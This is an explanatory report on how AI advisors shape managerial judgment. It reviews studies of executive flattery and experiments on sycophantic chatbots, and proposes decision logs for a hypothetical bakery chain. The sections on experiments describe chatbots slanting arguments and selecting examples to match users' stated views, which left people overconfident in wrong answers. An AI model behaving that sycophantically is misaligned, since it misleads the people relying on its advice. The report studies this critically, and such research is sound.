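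Past success could explain much of the link between persistence and declining profitability in the study. In trucking, past success had a published correlation of 0.25 with persistence and −0.44 with the later change in profitability. Even if persistence had no effect, those two relationships would produce a correlation of about −0.11 between persistence and the change in profitability (0.25 × −0.44). The actual figure was −0.12. For airlines, the same calculation gives −0.24, compared with an actual −0.39. That leaves some room for persistence to have done harm, but 25 airlines are too few to be confident. This check is rough because it ignores the study's other controls, such as company size. Still, it suggests that the study is better evidence that success leads to persistence than that persistence led to decline.

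Audia and colleagues studied the psychology by having 168 business students each run a simulated mobile phone company for thirteen simulated years. For the first eight years, heavy spending on advertising and sales staff worked well. Deregulation and slower growth then made price cuts and alliances with other companies more effective. The researchers had given some students, chosen at random, better guidance at the start, which made them more successful in the early years.

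The more successful students kept expanding the old strategy for longer after conditions changed, and their profits fell further as a result. The fall in profits is weak evidence about real firms, because the researchers had programmed the old strategy to stop working, but the students' persistence is more informative. Most of them noticed the government's intervention, yet this made no difference to how much they persisted. Like the flattered chief executives, they had the relevant information and did not act on it.

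Students could also buy opinions from simulated executives, some of whom had supported the company's founder in the past and some of whom had questioned the founder's judgment. Successful students bought about as much information overall as the others but somewhat less from the critics. Audia and colleagues concluded that avoiding critics helped explain their persistence. However, the simple correlation between consulting critics and persisting was only −0.11. Persistence was more closely related to ambitious goals (0.50) and confidence in one's own ability (0.40). This looks like the confidence trap that Levinthal and March described, where confidence grows faster than competence.

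Unlike the other students in the experiment, the successful ones had received detailed advice about which strategies would work, and they may have persisted partly because they trusted it. The experiment therefore does not isolate the effect of success, but it is more relevant to AI because these students resemble a manager whose advisor has been right for years and who does not notice when the advice goes out of date.

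Maurizio Zollo's research on bank mergers also links managers' sense of past success to worse results later. Given this research and the work of Audia and colleagues, a firm cannot blame its AI advisor merely because its managers are clinging to an old strategy. Successful managers did that long before AI, so the firm would need to show that its managers do it more with the advisor than without it.

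### How independent the evidence is

The studies of flattery, friends and boards are weaker evidence together than three independent studies would be, because James Westphal co-wrote all three and they use similar questionnaires with executives and directors in one country. A weakness in the method could therefore affect all of them. For instance, colleagues who know that a company is failing may rate its leader's judgment more harshly as a result (the halo effect), which would make the leader look more overconfident.

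No other team seems to have published a direct replication of the flattery study, and one would be difficult to carry out. Both surveys of chief executives had a response rate of 42%. *Surveying the Upper Echelons* (Borgholthaus, Bourgoin and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2006 review that found that executives were answering fewer surveys and that the decline was likely to continue. Park and colleagues found no sign that differences between the executives who replied and those who did not affected the results, but they could check this only with the information they had.

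The findings also may not apply outside the United States. Park and colleagues note that psychologists disagree about whether people in countries such as China and Japan overrate themselves as much as Americans do, or overrate themselves on different qualities, such as being cooperative.

The flattery study is good evidence of a pattern and moderate evidence of causation. It measured flattery before strategic change and strategic change before later performance, which is the right order for a causal claim, and it tested the most obvious alternative explanations. However, it was not an experiment that randomly assigned some leaders to receive more agreement than others.

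### What carries over to AI advisors

An AI advisor can agree with a manager far more often than a colleague can. The average colleague in the flattery study gave three or four exaggerated compliments a year, and the executives in the advice study consulted outsiders about nine times a year. A manager can ask an AI model for its opinion nine times in a morning. The effect may not grow in proportion, because repeated agreement might affect people less as they get used to it. No study of human flattery covers anything like that frequency.

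The effect probably depends on whether managers regard the AI model as an expert. Park and colleagues found that favorable press coverage of a chief executive was also associated with less strategic change, but the relationship disappeared once they accounted for flattery from colleagues. They attribute this to executives respecting other executives' opinions on strategy more than journalists'. Managers could treat an AI model like either group, but in the Charter survey about a third of executives said they trust AI more than their own judgment, which suggests that many would treat it more like a respected colleague than like a journalist.

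At poorly performing companies, flattery was more strongly linked to persistence when colleagues used subtle forms of it, such as presenting a compliment as a request for advice. An AI reply that works through the arguments before agreeing with the manager may be similarly persuasive because it reads like analysis.

The clearest difference between human flatterers and AI models is motive. The executives' colleagues had something to gain, since a well-connected chief executive can recommend people for board seats and senior jobs. An AI model has no career to advance, but training on approval can still make it agree too readily. Its agreement could even be more convincing, because a manager who would suspect an ambitious subordinate has no such reason to suspect software.

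Many people have heard that chatbots flatter their users, so they may discount what a chatbot tells them, but research on human flattery gives some reason to doubt that they would discount it enough. Park and colleagues cite experiments in which people readily recognized flattery aimed at others but were less suspicious of flattery aimed at themselves. They also cite work showing that compliments can have some influence even when the recipient suspects they are insincere. We can't tell from these studies whether the same holds for a machine that people expect to be agreeable.

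People also mainly flatter the powerful. In the study by Park and colleagues, chief executives with prestigious connections received the most flattery, especially from people of lower standing. An AI model can agree with anyone who consults it, so a junior property manager at the bakery chain could receive a kind of reassurance that used to go mainly to the boss. That might spread overconfidence through the company, but it might also bring some disagreements into the open in a firm where people keep their doubts to themselves. A director who privately thinks the strategy is failing may be more willing to say so at the next board meeting after an AI model agrees.

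Flattery in the earlier studies mostly reinforced strategies that executives already regarded as their own. AI agreement can also have the opposite effect, because a manager who is eager to abandon a strategy can get an AI model to agree with that too. An organization that looked only for excessive persistence would miss the damage from managers changing course too readily.

An AI advisor could also take the place of the outsiders whom struggling executives stop consulting. McDonald and Westphal observed that chief executives are often reluctant to ask their directors for advice when results are poor, perhaps because they fear looking indecisive. They need not fear that with a chatbot. A model that draws on experience from other industries and challenges the executive's plan would resemble the advisors who were not friends, whose advice was associated with more strategic change and generally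 better performance later. It would resemble the friends if it mostly confirmed what the executive already thinks. The same model might do either, depending on how the executive asks the question.

People who flatter their boss usually have their own opinions, which they may voice elsewhere. *Those Closest Wield the Sharpest Knife* (Keeves, Westphal and McDonald, 2017) found that flattering a chief executive can lead managers to resent and undermine that person. The survey covered more than 3,800 senior managers, according to the Daily Herald's *Bosses, be warned*, and those who flattered their boss more were more likely to admit criticizing the boss to journalists. Westphal attributes this to people finding flattery demeaning and blaming the person they flatter. Even when such criticism is unfair, a board can learn from it that the praise inside the company left something out, but an AI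 advisor is unlikely to complain to a reporter.

Flattery from an AI model is much easier to test, however. A company can ask a model for advice, then ask again in a new conversation while pretending to hold the opposite view, all within a few minutes. A colleague would remember the first conversation. Researchers can also vary how agreeable a model is and randomly assign people to different versions, which was never practical with chief executives' friends and colleagues.

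## What experiments show about AI advice and judgment

Several research teams have run experiments of this kind, and their results conflict. In one, people who worked with an ordinary chatbot solved a puzzle about a fifth as often as people who saw random examples. In another, people answered more accurately with a chatbot than without it, even though it slanted its arguments toward what they already thought. Both teams recruited hundreds of people and registered their plans in advance, so neither result is easy to dismiss.

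### How true examples can mislead a rational person

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), Batista and Griffiths modeled what happens to a perfectly rational person whose advisor chooses examples to fit that person's view. This person is a Bayesian, who revises the odds of a hypothesis according to how much more likely the new evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false.

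Suppose the bakery chain's property director starts out thinking stations are equally likely to be good sites, where 80% of bakeries succeed, or ordinary sites, where 50% do. In fact, they are ordinary. Each success she hears about multiplies the odds that stations are good by 1.6 (0.8/0.5), and each failure multiplies them by 0.4 (0.2/0.5).

If the advisor picks station bakeries at random, ten examples will typically include five successes and five failures, and the director's belief that stations are good will fall from 50% to about 10%. But if she mentions that she favours stations, and the advisor picks examples that look the way they would if she were right, ten examples will typically include eight successes and two failures. Her belief will then rise from 50% to 87%, and to 98% after twenty examples. Every example could be a real bakery, and her arithmetic is correct. Her only mistake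 is to treat the examples as independent evidence when the advisor chose them to match her hypothesis.

The general argument has the same form. After n examples, the person's belief in a hypothesis h depends on

log p(h) + log p(d<sub>1</sub>|h) + … + log p(d<sub>n</sub>|h),

where p(h) is the initial belief and p(d|h) is the probability of example d if h is true. When the examples come from the real world, this sum eventually favours the hypothesis whose predictions are closest to the truth. When they come from the user's own hypothesis, it eventually favours that hypothesis, whatever the truth is.

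Batista and Griffiths also showed that such conversations do not move a group's average belief toward the truth. Suppose many directors start at even odds, and half tell the advisor that stations are good while the other half say they are ordinary. After one example each, the average belief that stations are good is 55% in the first half and 45% in the second. The overall average stays at 50%, whichever view is correct. With more examples, the two halves move further apart.

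The argument assumes that the user does not know how the advisor selects its examples and that the examples carry no information beyond what the user's own hypothesis implies. The second assumption may not hold for a real AI model, which can know things about stations that the director does not.

### The hidden-rule experiment

To test the argument, Batista and Griffiths gave 557 people a version of a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and tried to work out the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers must be even. They stated a guess, rated their confidence in it, and received another sequence from a chatbot running GPT-5.1. They made three guesses in all.

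Someone who guesses "numbers that go up by two" learns nothing from 8-10-12, since it fits both the guess and the real rule. The sequence 2-8-14 would show that the guess is too narrow. The researchers gave the chatbot different instructions for different groups:

| What the chatbot did | Found the rule | Average change in confidence (100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Gave random sequences of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
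| Gave sequences that contradicted the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Gave sequences that fitted the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Ran the puzzle with no instructions on choosing sequences | 5.9% | +5.4 |

People who used ordinary GPT-5.1 did about as badly as people whose chatbot was instructed to confirm their guesses, and both groups became more confident. The gap between ordinary GPT-5.1 and random sequences was far too large to be chance. Sequences that contradicted people's guesses clearly reduced their confidence in wrong answers, but the experiment does not establish that these sequences helped people find the right one, because the difference in discovery between confirming and contradicting sequences was not statistically significant.

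One possible reason is that a contradiction rules out only the current guess. After seeing 2-8-14, a person may move to "numbers that go up by equal steps", whereas a random sequence such as 14-2-8 rules out several wrong ideas. If the same is true in business, a firm that tells its advisor to argue against every plan may gain less than one that asks for the results of all comparable projects.

A fifth group used a chatbot that praised them enthusiastically but had no instructions about which sequences to give, and 11.8% of them found the rule. Each group had roughly a hundred people, so the difference from ordinary GPT-5.1 could be chance, but there is no sign that praise did harm beyond that caused by the choice of examples.

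More people dropped out of the random group than the others, and 16.1% of the random group gave no final confidence rating. If all of those people had failed to find the rule, the group's success rate would still have been about 25%. The puzzle is a larger limitation. It took about five minutes, had little at stake, and had a true rule broader than most people's guesses, which is when confirming examples are least useful. Batista and Griffiths note that looking for confirmation can be efficient when the thing sought is rare.

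Managers can easily make the same kind of narrow guess. Suppose bakeries do well anywhere with heavy foot traffic, but the chain's managers believe they do well only in stations. Every successful station shop fits both rules. An advisor that kept supplying such examples would say nothing false, and the managers would keep opening shops in stations without learning that a busy high street would work just as well.

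### Slanted advice that still helped

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), by Conlon and Schwardmann, reports an experiment with a wider range of tasks and a group that received no AI advice. About 1,500 US adults each made ten decisions drawn from a set of thirty. The decisions included forecasting a company's earnings, setting cola production before knowing the demand, splitting $1,000 between a savings account and a stock fund, and choosing how much money to give a stranger.

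Before each decision, participants said which way they were leaning. The researchers then randomly assigned them to decide without a chat, to talk to a chatbot resembling ordinary ChatGPT, or to talk to one instructed to help them feel confident in their leaning. The chats lasted about three minutes, and the suggested opening message included the participant's leaning.

The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the user's leaning, and 62% of the arguments it raised were on the user's side. Yet people with opposite leanings ended up closer together after chatting with it, when taking its arguments at face value should have pushed them further apart. Without a chat, their average choices differed by 1.03 standard deviations, and the chat reduced that gap by 0.22, or about a fifth. On the seven tasks with a correct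 answer, errors also shrank by 0.12 standard deviations.

The 0.22 figure probably overstates the effect a little. Three of the tasks offered only two options, and if nearly everyone who leans toward an option would choose it anyway, almost any disturbance will move the group toward the other option. When the researchers used participants' stated certainty instead of their choices on those tasks, the convergence was 0.13. Ten tasks showed at least marginally significant convergence, and only one, pricing two bags of coffee, showed divergence. At that standard of significance, chance alone would produce about one or two apparent divergences in thirty tasks.

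The more sycophantic chatbot, which was instructed to build users' confidence, gave 77% of its arguments on the user's side. People who talked to it ended up farther apart than people who talked to the ordinary chatbot, and about as far apart as people who got no advice. These results give firms a reason to prefer a less sycophantic advisor, but no evidence that using an AI advisor is worse than using none.

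Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, and 82.3% wrongly predicted that a sycophantic AI would push people apart. The survey asked about sycophancy first, which may have encouraged that answer. Still, the argument for that prediction was plausible, and its failure is a reason to be careful with longer arguments about how agreeable advice might affect a whole firm.

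The researchers also sent the same opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies, including the models behind the leading consumer products in September 2026. The ordinary chatbot in the experiment was more sycophantic than about three-quarters of these models, although every one of them gave more supporting than opposing arguments on average. There was no significant trend after 2024. This comparison covers only first replies, not long conversations or stored user profiles, both of which may increase agreement.

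Convergence also doesn't prove improvement, since two managers can converge on a mistaken view. On the 23 tasks without a correct answer, the experiment shows only that people's choices became more alike and that they grew more confident in them. March's simulation suggests that this could even harm an organization, because advice that improves each manager's decision today might leave the firm with fewer differences to learn from.

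### Whether people discount flattery

Conlon and Schwardmann think the benefit came mainly from information. Choices converged more in conversations where the chatbot stated more checkable facts, gave a larger share of opposing arguments or, on tasks with a correct answer, mentioned a number close to it. Longer chats did not produce more convergence, which counts against the idea that people simply needed time to think. Flattery did not seem to make criticism easier to accept.

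To explain why the slant did not cancel the benefit, they use the model mentioned earlier, in which users subtract the slant they expect. Let s be the AI's own estimate, β its shift toward the user's leaning, and b the shift the user expects. The user averages the corrected advice with their own initial view, giving the advice a weight of w. If two users with opposite leanings start a distance G apart, the advice changes that distance by

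w × [2(β − b) − G].

In the earlier example of the seventh station shop, the property director expected $620,000 and the AI reported $580,000, which was $40,000 above its own estimate of $540,000. Suppose the finance manager expects $500,000 and the AI shifts its estimate down by the same amount, reporting $500,000. If both people know about the shift, they both work back to $540,000. If they give that figure and their own views equal weight, the director settles on $580,000 and the manager on $520,000, so the gap between them falls from $120,000 to $60,000.

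If neither suspects a shift, they settle on $600,000 and $500,000, and the gap still narrows to $100,000. It would widen only if the unsuspected shift were more than $60,000, half of the original gap. In the model, advice also helps less when the size of the shift varies unpredictably, because a sensible user then gives it less weight.

In this model, a director who expected $560,000, and so was nearly right, would hear $580,000 and settle on $570,000 if she took the advice at face value. In general, the advice makes an unsuspecting user's estimate worse when the slant is in the same direction as their error and larger than it. This would harm good judges the most. If everyone at the chain is optimistic about stations, their errors will all be in the same direction, and there will be no skeptical colleague with a different figure for comparison.

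This model's conclusion is more optimistic than Batista and Griffiths' because its AI gives the user new information. The message contains s, so subtracting the slant leaves something useful. In Batista and Griffiths' model, the examples depend only on what the user has said, so a user who corrected for that would have no information left.

The evidence for discounting is indirect. Participants who used AI at least weekly converged more than those who used it less, as they would if experience had taught them how much flattery to expect. But the researchers did not measure those expectations, and frequent users may differ in other ways, such as knowing how to get useful facts out of a chatbot.

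Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated an ideally rational user talking to a sycophantic chatbot. The user could become dangerously confident in a false belief, even after being told that the chatbot might be sycophantic, and even when the chatbot could not invent facts. Knowing that an advisor may be slanted is much less useful than knowing how slanted it is. Managers may also find it easier to discount a forecast, which they can adjust, than a list of true examples, where nothing looks exaggerated.

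### Managers and business owners

AI advice did worse in the experiment closest to ordinary management. In *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025) asked nearly 300 managers and executives to forecast Nvidia's share price. Some then discussed the question with peers, others consulted ChatGPT, and everyone could revise their forecast. The ChatGPT users became more optimistic and overconfident, and their forecasts became less accurate than before, while those who talked to peers became more cautious and their forecasts improved.

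The participants were executives, and the researchers could check their forecasts against a real outcome. However, all the forecasts were about Nvidia's share price. If the price had risen sharply, the same optimism would have looked like good judgment. Three hundred people forecasting one event provide much less evidence about whether advice improves forecasts than three hundred people forecasting different events.

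Sycophancy may have had little to do with this result. Parra-Moyano and colleagues suggest several other explanations, including the AI's reliance on past trends, executives' deference to an apparent authority, and the caution that comes from discussing a forecast with other people. *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (Chen, Green and colleagues, 2025) supports the first explanation. It found that language models' forecasts overestimated how much recent trends in share prices would continue. The forecasts were also too optimistic, and their stated ranges were too narrow. Relying on such a model could make a manager too optimistic and overconfident even if the model never agreed with them.

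A firm needs to know whether its advisor is sycophantic or merely optimistic, because managers can avoid sycophancy by hiding their opinions from the advisor, but this does not prevent optimism.

*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, by Otis, Clarke and colleagues, reports an older field experiment with 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs. The researchers gave a randomly selected group of them access to a business assistant built on GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and followed the entrepreneurs for five months. The version published in *Management Science* reports no clear average effect on revenues or profits.

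The average seems to combine opposite effects. Entrepreneurs who were already doing well did just over 15% better with the assistant, while those who were doing poorly did about 8% worse. Otis and colleagues found that the two groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, but differed in which advice they followed and how they carried it out.

The trial shows that the user's own judgment can determine whether advice helps. When an advisor offers five suggestions, the user can pick the one they wanted to hear, so a firm could get much the same result from balanced advice as from sycophantic advice. However, the trial was not about sycophancy, and it used GPT-4, which is far less capable than current models.

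### Disputes and politics

The clearest evidence of harm comes from questions about people's own conduct. The final version of *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, which Cheng, Lee and colleagues published in *Science* in 2026, reports three experiments with 2,405 people. In the live experiment, 800 participants discussed real conflicts with an AI. Those who talked to a sycophantic AI rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale than those who talked to a non-sycophantic one, and about half a point less willing to repair the relationship.

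The sycophantic AI endorsed people's actions about as often as commercial models did at the time, so its behaviour was realistic. Its replies were less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or discuss that person's point of view. Similarly, in a business review, an advisor given only the property director's account of a failed shop may never bring up the finance manager's.

However, these experiments did not include a group without AI. In an experiment with written scenarios, the comparison group read a reply that agreed with the public consensus that the user was in the wrong. Some of the difference between the groups could therefore come from the benefit of being challenged. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues instead compared a sycophantic AI with a neutral one in a single conversation about a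 conflict. They found that the sycophantic AI did not make the 1,099 participants blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less.

Confidence followed a similar pattern in their three-week study. People who talked to the sycophantic AI felt more certain of their views than people who talked to one that challenged them, but no more certain than people who talked to the neutral one. Their certainty did not grow over the three weeks, but their sense that the AI understood them did. They were also more inclined to act on its advice.

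People may also resist correction of their political opinions. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, ran three experiments with 3,285 people, four political topics and four language models. According to Batista and Griffiths, brief conversations with sycophantic AI made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and made people rate themselves more highly compared with the average person. Conlon and Schwardmann point out that standard models had no effect on attitudes in these experiments. The changes came from models explicitly told to be sycophantic or to disagree.

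That distinction matters because most firms will use something close to a standard model. But the political experiments offer little evidence that people discount flattery. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* quotes the researchers warning about people's "blindness to sycophantic AI".

The experiments also give mixed results on how much sycophancy people want. Participants in the dispute experiments trusted the sycophantic AI more and rated its replies higher. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one, mostly because they felt it understood them. But participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's study found the extra-sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. Both results make sense if people like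 roughly the amount of agreement that ordinary products already provide. Either way, a firm cannot judge its AI advisor by how satisfied its managers are.

### Why the results might differ

The experiments compare AI advice with different alternatives and use different tasks, which may explain much of the conflict.

| Experiment | AI advice compared with | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batista and Griffiths | Random examples | Finding a hidden rule | Ordinary AI led fewer people to the rule |
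| Conlon and Schwardmann | No advice | Thirty economic decisions | Ordinary AI brought choices closer and improved accuracy |
| Parra-Moyano and colleagues | Discussion with peers | Forecasting a share price | Forecasts became less accurate |
| Cheng, Lee and colleagues | A less sycophantic AI | Judging one's own part in a dispute | Sycophantic AI made people surer they were right |
| Otis and colleagues | No AI assistant | Running a small business | Strong performers gained and weak ones lost |

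An ordinary AI advisor can be better than no advice and still worse than a good alternative. If the property director would otherwise decide alone, Conlon and Schwardmann's result is the relevant one, and she would probably do better to ask the AI. If she would otherwise ask the finance manager, the forecasting experiment is closer to her situation, and asking the AI instead may be a mistake. A firm that introduces an AI advisor therefore needs to know what the advisor is replacing.

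The type of question may matter as much. People have more pride at stake when deciding whether they treated a friend badly than when deciding how much cola to produce. For a firm, choosing the next site resembles the economic tasks, but explaining why the last one failed resembles the dispute, because the person asking is often the person responsible. If that comparison is right, the same advisor could improve a firm's forecasts and damage its reviews of past decisions. No experiment has tested both kinds of question on the same managers.

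Advice should also help more when the AI has useful facts that the user lacks. In the economic experiment, the chatbot could point out a neglected risk or work through a formula, whereas in the disputes it had only one side's account. An AI can add facts when a bakery manager asks about typical rents near stations. If the manager asks why last year's shop failed, the AI may have only the manager's explanation to go on, unless it can also see the sales records.

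These explanations fit the results, but the results come from separate studies that used different people, models and measures. A direct test would give the same managers the same decisions and vary both the alternative to AI advice and the information available to the AI.

### Teams, real outcomes and years of use

Almost all of these experiments studied people deciding alone. Even in the forecasting experiment, managers consulted either their peers or ChatGPT, not both. In a firm, the property director might bring the AI's answer to a meeting where the finance manager challenges it, or everyone might see the answer and decide that a meeting is unnecessary. The experiments do not show which is more likely.

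These experiments also leave out most of the learning loop. Participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment made ten unrelated decisions, so the result of one could not teach them how to make the next. The advice had about the same effect in the first five decisions as in the last five, which is mildly reassuring about repeated use within an hour. In the hidden-rule puzzle, people revised their ideas over several rounds, but their new evidence came from the chatbot rather than from the results of their own decisions.

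None of the experiments had people make a decision, see how it turned out, discuss the reasons with an AI advisor and then decide again, so we don't know what share of failures an advisor leads managers to excuse. That share was the crucial number in the bakery product-launch example. We can't calculate it from a one-point change on a seven-point scale of how much people felt they were in the right.

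The Kenyan trial came closest to a real learning loop, because the entrepreneurs had months to see what happened to their businesses. But revenues and profits do not show what lessons the entrepreneurs drew. An entrepreneur can earn more by following a good suggestion and still be wrong about which part of it helped.

The longest of these studies, the trial in Kenya, lasted five months, and the next longest, on personal advice, lasted three weeks. In McDonald and Westphal's research, the link between friends' advice and worse performance appeared only after three years, so all of these experiments would have ended too early to detect a similar effect. During a longer study, developers would probably replace the model several times. A firm's own dated records of what it asked, what it decided and what happened may therefore be the only evidence that covers the whole period.

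## Recording decisions so that outcomes can be judged

A decision log is a record of what people decided, why, and what they expected, written before they know the outcome. Keeping one is the first of the four tasks because the other three depend on it. If the bakery chain's managers wait until a station shop has failed before asking what they expected of it, they will have to rely on memory, and knowing the result changes what people remember.

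### Why memory is not enough

People who learn an outcome tend to think it was more predictable than it was, a tendency psychologists call hindsight bias. Fischhoff, in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003), gave students short descriptions of unfamiliar events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Some students estimated the chances of four possible outcomes from the description alone. Others read the same description with one outcome, often a false one, added as fact. In one group, students who weren't told the outcome gave the British a 34% chance of winning, while those told that the British had won put it at 57%. Across 24 comparisons, reporting an outcome always raised its estimated probability, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

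Fischhoff then asked other students to answer as if they did not know the outcome. Their estimates were still 9.2 points too high, and they misjudged which facts would have seemed important. Similarly, a property director who knows that a shop failed may believe that the high rent had always worried her.

People also misremember forecasts they really made. Before President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union, people estimated the chances of various events, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, they remembered their estimates as higher than they had been for events they thought had happened, and lower for events they thought had not. Fischhoff argued that this makes it harder to learn, because people who underestimate how often they were surprised see little reason to change the beliefs behind their forecasts.

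Attempts to repeat the 1975 work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one success, with 890 participants, and two later failures. Cassar and Craig (2009), in *An investigation of hindsight bias in nascent venture activity*, found some evidence of the bias among people who had given up on starting a company, who recalled a lower chance of success than they had stated at the time. The size of the bias is therefore uncertain, but writing down a forecast is an easy precaution.

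Even a reviewer who remembers the forecast correctly may judge the decision by its result, a tendency called outcome bias. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician went ahead with a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, although 8% of patients die from it. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the man survived and −0.05 when he died, even though the physician knew the same things in both cases.

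*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated this experiment with 692 people and found a larger effect. One likely reason is that the students in the original experiment rated both versions of each case, and many said they had repeated their earlier answer. The bias appeared even among people who said outcomes should not count.

Baron and Hershey point out that when a reviewer does not know what the decision-maker knew, a bad result is a reason to suspect that the decision-maker overlooked something. A decision log reduces this guesswork by recording what the decision-maker knew, but it does not prevent outcome bias. In *Looking back on the London Olympics*, Blank, Diedenhofen and Musch treat outcome bias and hindsight bias as independent effects, so a reviewer with an accurate record of the forecast could still mark down an unlucky decision.

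Good results can also change how people describe how they worked. This is an example of the halo effect, the tendency to infer specific qualities from a general impression. *Misunderstanding the Nature of Company Performance* (Rosenzweig, 2007) describes experiments in which the psychologist Barry Staw told some groups that they had performed well and others that they had performed badly, though all had performed about equally well. Members who thought their group had succeeded remembered it as more cohesive, more open to change and better at communicating.

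Rosenzweig argues that the same effect distorted the findings of the 1982 bestseller *In Search of Excellence*. The book drew partly on interviews and press accounts to identify practices that 43 outstanding companies shared. Over the next five years, profitability fell at 30 of the 35 companies with available data. Some decline is normal for companies picked at their peak, but the descriptions of their management probably owed a lot to their success. Collecting more descriptions of this kind does not help, because they are all biased in the same direction. If the bakery chain asks its managers in two years whether the AI's advice on a site was thorough, a profitable shop will probably make the advice seem better than it was.

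### How well people judge AI's benefits

Managers may also misjudge how much AI is helping them while they use it. METR, an organization that measures what AI models can do, found a large error of this kind in a randomized trial. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) studied 16 software developers working on 246 real tasks in projects they had contributed to for five years on average. The developers forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and the researchers then decided at random whether to allow AI for that task.

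Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the study they estimated that it had cut their time by 20%.

The developers were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longest. But they could not see how long the same task would have taken under the other condition, so finishing about fifteen tasks each did little to correct their belief about AI. A manager who follows an AI's advice likewise sees the result of that decision but not of the one she would have made alone. A decision log cannot show what that other result would have been, but it can record what she intended to do before she asked the AI.

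The slowdown probably no longer holds. It was uncertain even for the tools of early 2025. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, a reanalysis that allows for the usual differences between trials, put the probability of a slowdown at 66–79%. In February 2026, METR reported a follow-up with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Developers from the original trial took 18% less time with AI and new recruits took 4% less, but both results were also consistent with no effect. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had left some tasks out of the study because they did not want to do them without AI. That probably hid some of the benefit, and METR thinks a real speed-up is likely.

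METR's later work also points to gains but doesn't establish how large they are. In a METR survey published in May 2026, 349 technical workers reported that AI made them about three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. In November, METR published a study of Anthropic, the company that develops Claude. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before and tentatively attributed most of the acceleration to AI assistance. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

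METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people using Anthropic's Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people using its Opus 4.6 achieved in eight hours. Nobody in the pilot worked without AI, so it measures the difference between the two models. The 2025 trial is still a useful warning to firms that people can be wrong about whether a tool helps them, even after weeks of using it.

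### What to write down

Here is an invented entry for the bakery chain's seventh station shop, written by the property director.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| View before consulting AI (2 November 2026, 9:10) | Open at Riverside station. I expect first-year sales of about $620,000 because it has more commuters than our last two stations. The rent is my main worry. |
| Options | Riverside station; a high-street unit on Mill Road; no new shop this year. |
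| Probability | 70% that Riverside meets the target below. |
| Success measure and date | Till sales of at least $550,000 from 1 February 2027 to 31 January 2028. The finance manager will check on 14 February 2028. We will make an allowance only if the station closes for more than ten days. |
| Result that would end the project | Sales below $35,000 in each of May, June and July 2027. We would then use the break clause in the lease. |
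| Exact prompt and reply | Full text attached. The prompt gave the rent and passenger counts and included "I'm keen on this one." The reply forecast $580,000 and recommended opening. |
| Model version | Assistant 4.1, company account, memory switched on. |
| View afterwards (2 November 2026, 10:05) | Still Riverside. I now expect $600,000, with an 80% chance of meeting the target. The reply said that sales at stations like this vary little. |

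The director completes the first five fields before she opens the AI model. Her initial view is the hardest thing to recover later, and without it nobody can tell whether the advice changed her mind or came after she had already decided. McDonald and Westphal faced this problem when they studied executives who consulted friends. She should also keep her initial view out of the prompt, to avoid a sycophantic reply. In this entry she revealed it by writing "I'm keen on this one", which the chain can see only because she saved the exact wording.

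Comparing the two views can reveal changes that the director might miss. Her sales forecast fell by $20,000, but her confidence in meeting the target rose by ten points. This is possible if she now thinks sales are less variable, but if her expectations follow a bell curve, the range of sales she considers likely must have shrunk by more than half. One sentence about similar stations is little evidence for so large a change, and the finance manager could check whether the sentence was true before anyone signs the lease.

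If managers list the options before consulting the AI model, they can see whether it added any. The probability they record needs to refer to the same target they will check later, since "70% confident in Riverside" is too vague to check.

The success measure should be a result the firm cares about. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* describes a study in which developers with AI wrote much more code but did not release as much new software. A firm that counted lines of code would have recorded a success. METR gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard in a fraction of the usual time, even though the project hardly needs one.

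In the entry, the managers also name a long station closure as the only excuse they will accept. If the shop takes $530,000 and someone blames roadworks, the reviewers may still decide that the roadworks mattered, but they will know that they are making an exception. The managers also record the result that would end the project, and the three summer months give them a date on which they have to discuss closing the shop. Without that date, a shop can miss its target and stay open for years because nobody has a particular reason to discuss closing it.

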